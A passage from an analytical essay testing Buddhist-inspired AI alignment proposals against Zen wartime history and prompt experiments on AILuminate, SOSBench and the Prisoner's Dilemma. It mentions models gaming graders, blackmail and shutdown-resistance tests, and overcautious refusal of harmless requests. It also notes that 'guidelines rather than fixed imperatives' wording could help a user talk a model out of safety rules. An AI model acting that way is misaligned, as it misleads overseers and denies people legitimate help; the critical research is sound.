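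Victoria's critics accept much of this but dispute his treatment of individuals. Kemmyō Taira Satō, a Shin Buddhist priest who had studied with Suzuki, replied in 2008 that Victoria had quoted Suzuki selectively and overlooked letters in which he criticised the militarists. Others have questioned Victoria's translations of Sawaki Kōdō, another famous master. Victoria has answered both criticisms, and the argument over Suzuki in particular remains unsettled.

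A different reply is that this wasn't traditional Zen. Robert Sharf has argued that reformers of the period remade Zen as a pure experience beyond morality and doctrine, and tied it to the supposed spirit of the Japanese nation. If so, its ethics had already been weakened, as the critics of mindfulness would expect. But Zen still had its monasteries, precepts and lineages, and a defender who calls every failure inauthentic can't learn anything from history.

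Some Buddhists resisted. Uchiyama Gudō, a Sōtō priest, condemned the emperor system and conscription, and the government executed him in 1911. His school expelled him and did not restore his status until 1993. In 1992, the school apologized for its conduct during the war, partly on the grounds that it had betrayed the Buddha's teaching. The tradition evidently contained reasons to oppose the war, but they had little influence when the state wanted support.

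This history has no comparison group, and Japanese Christians and many secular intellectuals also supported the war. It therefore can't show that Zen made anyone more violent, or that the precepts did nothing to improve how priests behaved. It does show that a full religious setting isn't enough to prevent people from supporting a war. A community that supervises its members can't restrain them once it has sided with the government, and the same would be true of any company or ministry that supervised an AI.

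### From people to language models

Laukkonen and colleagues argue that methods for countering human biases may work on AI systems because those systems learn from human culture and acquire similar biases. The biases are similar, but a method that reduces a bias in people may not reduce it in a system that picked it up by imitating them.

Meditators change by doing something repeatedly, such as returning their attention to the breath several hundred times in a session. Students with a mindfulness app do this without the scriptures. A language model has no breath to attend to, but its training data includes Śāntideva, probably in several translations, along with commentaries, monastic rules, many accounts of what meditation is like, and presumably wartime defences of killing. Since the religious setting is already in the training data, a developer is choosing which parts of it to strengthen,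 not really extracting compassion from it.

The human results most likely to carry over to AI are therefore the ones that depended on words. Williams and colleagues changed people's reactions with the language of loving-kindness alone, and the two kinds of mindfulness in the Canadian study differed by a few sentences. A developer can easily add sentences to a prompt or training document and test the model with and without them. The nine months of practice in the ReSource project have no obvious equivalent for a model. Further training changes a model's weights, but nothing in the human research indicates which changes would correspond to practising compassion.

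The Canadian experiment also gives reason to doubt Laukkonen and colleagues' claim that many benefits of meditation seem to come from changes in how a mind holds its goals and beliefs, and not from any particular beliefs or values. They use this claim to support building compassion into a system's structure. Both groups of meditators in Canada learned the same way of holding their thoughts, and the difference in their donations came from a set of values, including the value of other people's happiness. If the result holds up, there is weaker evidence that mindfulness and emptiness alone would make a system kind than that teaching it such values would.

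Some of the warnings may apply to AI better than the benefits do. Models can learn what a grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues found with o3, much as participants guess what an experimenter wants. The experiments on guilt suggest another problem, even if a model feels no guilt. If an agent deletes a customer's records by mistake, its developers want it to dwell on the mistake long enough to report it and recover the files, but a system trained to let go of whatever arises might move on to the next task. Developers would have to separately teach it to make amends.

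Psychologists also judge a course by its average effect, so they would count one that leads an additional one in three people to give up a seat as a great success. But the developer of a model that talks to millions of people has to worry about the cases in which training backfires. In the human studies, it tended to backfire in people who had little empathy or thought of themselves as separate from everyone else before they began to meditate, and nobody knows whether a language model resembles them.

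## Whether the claims can be tested, and what tests on AI models show

Language models are much easier to experiment on than meditators. A researcher can ask two copies of a model the same thousand questions, using prompts that differ by only one sentence. But experiments can test only the proposals' predictions, not their definitions or ideals.

### Ideals and predictions

Critics who call compassion-centred AI unfalsifiable have a case only if they mean predictions about its effects, not the bodhisattva vow itself. The vow is a promise, which can be rash or impossible to keep but is neither true nor false. The same is true of a hospital's promise to treat everyone who comes to its door, but if its managers add that the promise will reduce deaths in the district, anyone with the figures can check that prediction.

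Experiments can't refute definitions either, although a definition can be unhelpful. The table sorts some of the main statements from Doctor and colleagues and from Laukkonen and colleagues.

| Statement | Kind | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stress is the gap between a being's current state and its best state | Definition | No observation, though another definition may be more useful |
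| AI should care for all beings without favourites | Ideal | A moral argument, or a proof that nobody can build such an AI |
| Contemplative prompts make a model's answers safer | Prediction | Answers no safer than those an ordinary prompt produces |
| A system that sees itself and others as one process has less reason to seize power | Prediction | Such a system seeking power as often as others do |
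| Contemplative foundations keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable | Prediction | Misbehaviour that increases with capability |

Researchers can test the first prediction today. Before testing the second, they would need to establish how a system sees itself. They can't yet test the third on a superintelligence, but they could train a series of increasingly capable models and look for a trend.

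### Does care make an agent more intelligent?

Doctor and colleagues claim that care drives intelligence, which can be read either as a prediction or as true by definition. They define care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify and seek that relief. If an agent that looked after only itself begins to look after its neighbours, it identifies and seeks relief for more stress, so by these definitions it has become more intelligent. They write that including others' stress "necessarily increases the cognitive boundary of an individual and scales its intelligence". The word "necessarily" suits a claim that follows from definitions, but not an empirical finding, such as that exercise lengthens life.

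Even as a deduction, the argument has a gap, because an agent can widen its concern, meaning what it tries to do, without increasing its capacity to do it. A man who resolves to end world hunger has taken on more than a mechanic who resolves to fix a gearbox, but the mechanic may be much better at working out what to do next. Doctor and colleagues also describe intelligence as competence in reaching a goal despite changing circumstances. This definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of intelligence, and such competence doesn't automatically increase when an agent's concern widens.

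They separate concern from ability by giving each agent two light cones. In physics, an event's light cone contains everything that could have affected it or that it could affect, given that nothing travels faster than light. An agent's physical light cone contains the states it could reach. Its care light cone contains the states it cares about, whether or not it can reach them. If a woman hopes that any creatures in a distant galaxy are happy, they are in her care cone but outside her physical one. She may not care about the ants under her boots, though they are in her physical cone.

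According to Doctor and colleagues, taking the bodhisattva vow makes a person's care cone infinite, although the person otherwise functions much as before. If the care cone measures intelligence, the vow makes someone infinitely more intelligent without their learning anything, but if intelligence is competence, the vow has not increased it yet. They also write that goals cease to exist when the care cone shrinks to a point or expands to cover every possible state. The second case sounds like the bodhisattva's, and a theory that measures intelligence by the size of an agent's goals would then have nothing to measure, although a Mahāyāna philosopher might welcome an agent without goals.

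A measure based only on the range of a being's concern would rank Māra, the tempter, level with the bodhisattva, because he concerns himself with every being, even though he wishes them all ill. Doctor and colleagues rank him lower because he only wants beings to stay as they are, but that argument goes beyond the definitions and could be wrong. In the traditional story of the Buddha's awakening, Māra sends an army to frighten him and his own daughters to seduce him. To keep billions of different beings trapped, Māra would have to learn what frightens or tempts each of them.

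The most charitable reading is that the vow to help everyone works slowly. People who take it keep meeting problems they can't solve, so they go on learning long after others would have stopped. Researchers could test a version of this prediction on machines.

Researchers could train four copies of one model, each in a simulated town whose residents run short of food, spare parts and information. The first copy would earn rewards for relieving the residents' shortages, the second for building up its own stock, and the third for prolonging the shortages. The fourth would only predict what the residents will do. All four would need equal computing power and equally varied situations, since varied practice might make a model more capable whatever its aim. The researchers would then give all four problems unlike anything in the town, such as finding a fault in a program or interpreting an ambiguous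 contract.

If the copy that helped did best, that would be evidence for Doctor and colleagues' claim. If the copies that helped and hindered did equally well and both beat the self-centred one, the benefit would come from paying attention to others, whether to help or hinder them, and Māra would gain as much as a bodhisattva. If all four did equally well, the prediction would have failed in this setting.

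Doctor and colleagues ran no such experiment, and their evidence comes mainly from biology. Cells that share signals through gap junctions can build an organ, a goal no single cell could represent. When those connections break down, cells may go back to multiplying for themselves and treating the rest of the body as their surroundings, as they do in cancer. This supports the idea that connection enlarges what a group can achieve, but it doesn't show that caring about others makes an individual more intelligent. An army can also do far more than its soldiers could separately, even if they don't care about the enemy.

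### The AILuminate experiment

Laukkonen and colleagues tested the more modest prediction that contemplative prompts would improve a model's answers. They took 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of requests that could draw out harmful answers on subjects such as violent crime, self-harm and defamation. GPT-4o answered each request under seven conditions. In the standard condition it received only the request. In the others it also received a passage based on one of the four contemplative principles, on all four, or on "prior relaxation", which meant questioning its assumptions before answering. GPT-4o then scored every answer out of 100.

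| Prompt | Average score | Gain over standard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.4 | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

Every gain except the one for emptiness was too large to put down to chance. For the combined prompt, Laukkonen and colleagues report an effect size, or *d*, of 0.96. *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Here the difference was 15.3 points and the standard deviation was about 16. The average answer with the combined prompt therefore scored higher than about 83% of the standard answers. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large, and the reviews of meditation in people found effects about half that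 size.

The higher total score may not mean that the answers became safer. Laukkonen and colleagues wrote their own scoring instructions, in which harmfulness counted for 20% of the total, clear refusal for 15% and avoiding bias for 15%. The other half came from depth of wisdom, empathetic tone, constructive guidance and acknowledging uncertainty. The combined prompt directly asks for several of these qualities by telling the model to show compassion and be honest about uncertainty. If answers improved by about 31 points on those four criteria and not at all on the other three, the total would rise by as much as it did.

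The overall score mixes improvements in safety with improvements in kindness and usefulness, and two of the published examples show the difference. When a user asked for help cheating in a test, the model with the standard prompt refused in one short sentence. With the boundless-care prompt, it sympathised and suggested speaking to the teacher or studying the most important concepts that night. The second answer was kinder and more useful, but neither helped the user cheat. Another user asked for the easiest way to attack someone's moral character. The model gave some advice with the standard prompt, but with the combined prompt it gave a safer answer, recommending respectful dialogue.

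The instructions were also unclear on the criterion closest to safety. They defined harmfulness as the extent to which an answer could cause harm, and told the judge to give 100 to an answer that "fully meets this criterion". A judge following this literally would give the most dangerous answer full marks. GPT-4o probably applied the criterion as the researchers intended, but an experiment shouldn't depend on that.

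The larger weakness is that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Buddhist ideas. The standard condition added nothing to the request, while the contemplative prompts added a lot of text, told the model to think about consequences before answering, and used Buddhist ideas. Any of these could have raised the scores. A fair control would be a secular ethical prompt of the same length, which might ask the model to think about who could get hurt, admit what it doesn't know, and help with the problem behind the request.

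The prior-relaxation condition comes closest to such a control. In its first stage, the model considered its assumptions, the possible harms, the ethical issues and the limits of its knowledge, all in ordinary ethical language. Only the second stage added a sentence about emptiness. This condition produced about three fifths of the combined prompt's gain, while the prompt devoted to emptiness produced the smallest gain. The prompt using boundless care alone scored within about three points of the one combining all four principles, a difference that could be due to chance. A plain request to consider other people might therefore have done nearly as well, although the experiment can't settle that.

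*How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) controlled for length in a related experiment by including a set of rules with as many words as an instruction written in the language of virtue. The results were evidence against length as the explanation. But the pattern in Meta's Llama, which the researchers prompted in Japanese, did not recur in three other models, apart from a partial match in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A result from GPT-4o alone may also be specific to that model.

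### The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment

In a second experiment, Laukkonen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, play ten-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two cooperators each score more than two defectors. The contemplative prompts increased cooperation and the players' joint reward, with a *d* above 7.

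A *d* of 7 is almost unheard of in research on people. The heights of adults of the same sex have a standard deviation of about seven centimetres, so a *d* of 7 would mean a difference of half a metre between two groups' average heights. But a model given the same prompt may play nearly the same way every time, which makes the standard deviation very small and *d* very large. If a prompt raises cooperation from 20% to 90% of rounds, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, *d* is 7. It is also 7 if cooperation rises from 50% to 57% with a standard deviation of one point. A *d* of 7 therefore shows that the prompt changed the model's play very consistently, but not by how much.

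The change in play is unsurprising, because the non-duality passage includes an instruction to avoid "adversarial behaviors driven by self-centered priorities", and defecting for extra points is a clear example. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, had already examined whether GPT-3.5 could act on plain descriptions of altruism, cooperation, competition and selfishness in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Prompts like theirs would make good controls. If "be altruistic" raised cooperation as much as the contemplative passage, the Buddhist ideas would have added nothing in this game. If a prompt to be selfish lowered cooperation just as reliably, the experiment would mostly be measuring how well the model follows instructions.

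Cooperation isn't the same as compassion, either. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects cooperate by keeping quiet about their crime. Two petrol stations in a small town face the same choice when deciding whether to keep prices high, and if they cooperate, drivers pay more. A player who cooperates ten times with someone who always defects may be showing what proponents call "dumb compassion", because the other player learns that exploitation works. A better test of compassion would add a third party who loses whenever the two players cooperate, and record whether the model takes that person into account.

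Neither experiment provides much evidence about intrinsic alignment. Laukkonen and colleagues describe the prompting as extrinsic and hope to move on to intrinsic methods. A prompt is an outside instruction that whoever controls the system can delete.

To test the intrinsic version, researchers would have to train a model on the four principles and then remove every contemplative phrase from its prompts. They could give it a reason to defect, such as an operator who asks only for the highest possible score, and compare it with a model given the same amount of ordinary ethical training. They could also use the o3 study's method, giving two copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the copy that believed the grader rewards cooperation cooperated and the other defected, the training would have taught them to please the grader.

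### Tests on newer models

*Worldviews in Large Language Models*, which shares several authors with the pilot, tested a 171-word version of the combined prompt on eight models from six companies. It also avoided some of the pilot's problems. The models responded to 300 harmful scientific requests from a benchmark called SOSBench, on subjects such as chemistry and pharmacy. GPT-4o-mini labelled each response only as safe or unsafe, so a warm tone could not raise a model's score. On 5,450 responses, its labels agreed closely with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger judge.

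With no added prompt, three of the models gave safe answers more than 90% of the time, while the other five ranged from 36% to 72%. The share of safe answers rose sharply with the contemplative prompt, but also with a one-sentence prompt that told the model it was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes.

The researchers could tell these two effects apart because they also gave models 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Models playing the crooked accountant refused many more of these, so much of their extra safety came from refusing more of everything. The contemplative prompt increased such refusals only slightly. This is better evidence than the pilot's because it shows the prompt can help a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

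The experiment did not include a secular ethical prompt of similar length. Its other prompts were single sentences that gave the model an identity, such as "You are a philosopher." The authors acknowledge that other prompts might have similar effects.

They also looked for changes in belief that might explain the gain in safety. The closest match was a shift towards the view that moral standards are relative, which correlated at 0.66 with the change in safe answers (1 would be a perfect match). But it also correlated at 0.53 with refusals of harmless requests, so it may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. The result would surprise anyone who expects safety to come from unconditional care, although it fits the idea that no view is absolute.

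A further experiment came close to a secular control. The researchers had pairs of identical models talk freely for 60 messages, then gave them the harmful requests. Models that had room to improve gave safe answers more often afterwards. The gain was marginal for GPT-4.1 nano, however, and Grok 4.3 also refused about six times as many harmless requests. The largest gains followed conversations that drifted into profuse gratitude and meditative language, which Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss", but these conversations came mostly from different models than the others did. When two copies of DeepSeek V4 Flash discussed arithmetic instead, the model also became less likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers conclude that much of the effect may come from long conversation, and less of it from the spiritual content.

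The two most advanced models in the study, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were already close to full marks on the harmful requests, so the benchmark can't measure much further improvement. Companies have released stronger models since. *Toward Contemplative LLM* warns that new models can make earlier findings obsolete "almost immediately". In July 2026 its developers were still building the part of their framework that handles contemplative prompts. Once that part works, they could rerun a contemplative prompt and a secular control on every new model.

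These benchmarks also do not test the boldest predictions. Researchers can learn little about whether a system would acquire a hidden goal or resist being switched off from its refusal to explain how to make a poison. Better tests would be long tasks in which an agent could gain from deception, and the dilemmas Anthropic's researchers used to see whether models would resort to blackmail.

### When a failure counts

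Suppose a company trains a model on the four principles, and the model then deceives its users. Proponents could say the company only implemented the principles superficially. Laukkonen and colleagues already allow for carewashing and a shallow understanding of emptiness. If proponents attribute every failure to shallow understanding, no failure can count against the theory.

It is sometimes legitimate to blame a failed test on poor implementation. If a vaccine fails in a trial because someone left it in a warm van, the failure isn't evidence against the vaccine. Researchers can establish this from the temperature records without looking at who fell ill. Proponents of contemplative AI need a similar check that doesn't depend on how the model later behaves. For example, a team that trains a model to represent "self" and "other" more similarly could decide in advance how similar the model's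 internal activity for the two must become, then measure it before testing for deception. If the model met that threshold and still deceived people as often as a copy without the training, the team couldn't blame the implementation.

Laukkonen and colleagues' plan to compare AI systems with simulated agents could provide another such check. They add that the procedure needs "robust recoverability", meaning that researchers should first try it on simulated agents whose principles they already know. If it misclassifies a shallow agent as wise, or the reverse, they shouldn't trust its results for a language model.

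Laukkonen and colleagues describe their proposals as signposts and as scaffolding for a new research programme, and invite others to test them "from all angles". They say that existing benchmarks mostly measure outward behaviour, and they want new ones for a system's willingness to revise its beliefs, its ability to find its own errors, its recognition of shared interests, and its tendency to put the flourishing of sentient beings first.

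In a young field, proponents may reasonably blame an early failure on poor implementation, but they should then predict what a better implementation will do. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos argued that researchers may protect a central idea from early failures as long as it keeps leading them to new predictions that prove correct. In his view, a research programme degenerates when its defenders only explain failures away afterwards.

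New benchmarks could also repeat the pilot's mistake of rewarding contemplative language. A test of willingness to revise beliefs should include cases where the model should not revise them. The emptiness passage includes an instruction for a model to treat its directives as "guidelines rather than fixed imperatives". A user might say the same thing to talk a model out of a safety rule. The AILuminate pilot used single requests, so it couldn't show whether the passage makes a model more likely to give in to repeated pressure over a long conversation.

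Several results would count against particular claims, provided that researchers set the standard for success before they began:

- Secular ethical prompts of equal length improve safety as much as contemplative ones across many models. The prompts might still be useful, but the Buddhist ideas would not explain the improvement.
- A model trained on the four principles stops cooperating once the contemplative language disappears from its prompts, or once it believes that graders want something else. Its alignment would not be intrinsic.
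- Models that pass an independent check of their implementation still seek power or deceive people as often as models with ordinary training.
- The benefit shrinks as models become more capable, which is the opposite of what proponents predict for contemplative foundations.
- Training in emptiness makes a model quicker to abandon a sound safety rule under pressure.
- An agent that learned to relieve others' stress does no better on unfamiliar problems than one that learned to make it worse.

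The first test is also the easiest to run, because Laukkonen and colleagues have published the code for their AILuminate pilot. Another team could add a secular prompt, replace GPT-4o with several current models, and have a different judge score harm separately from tone.
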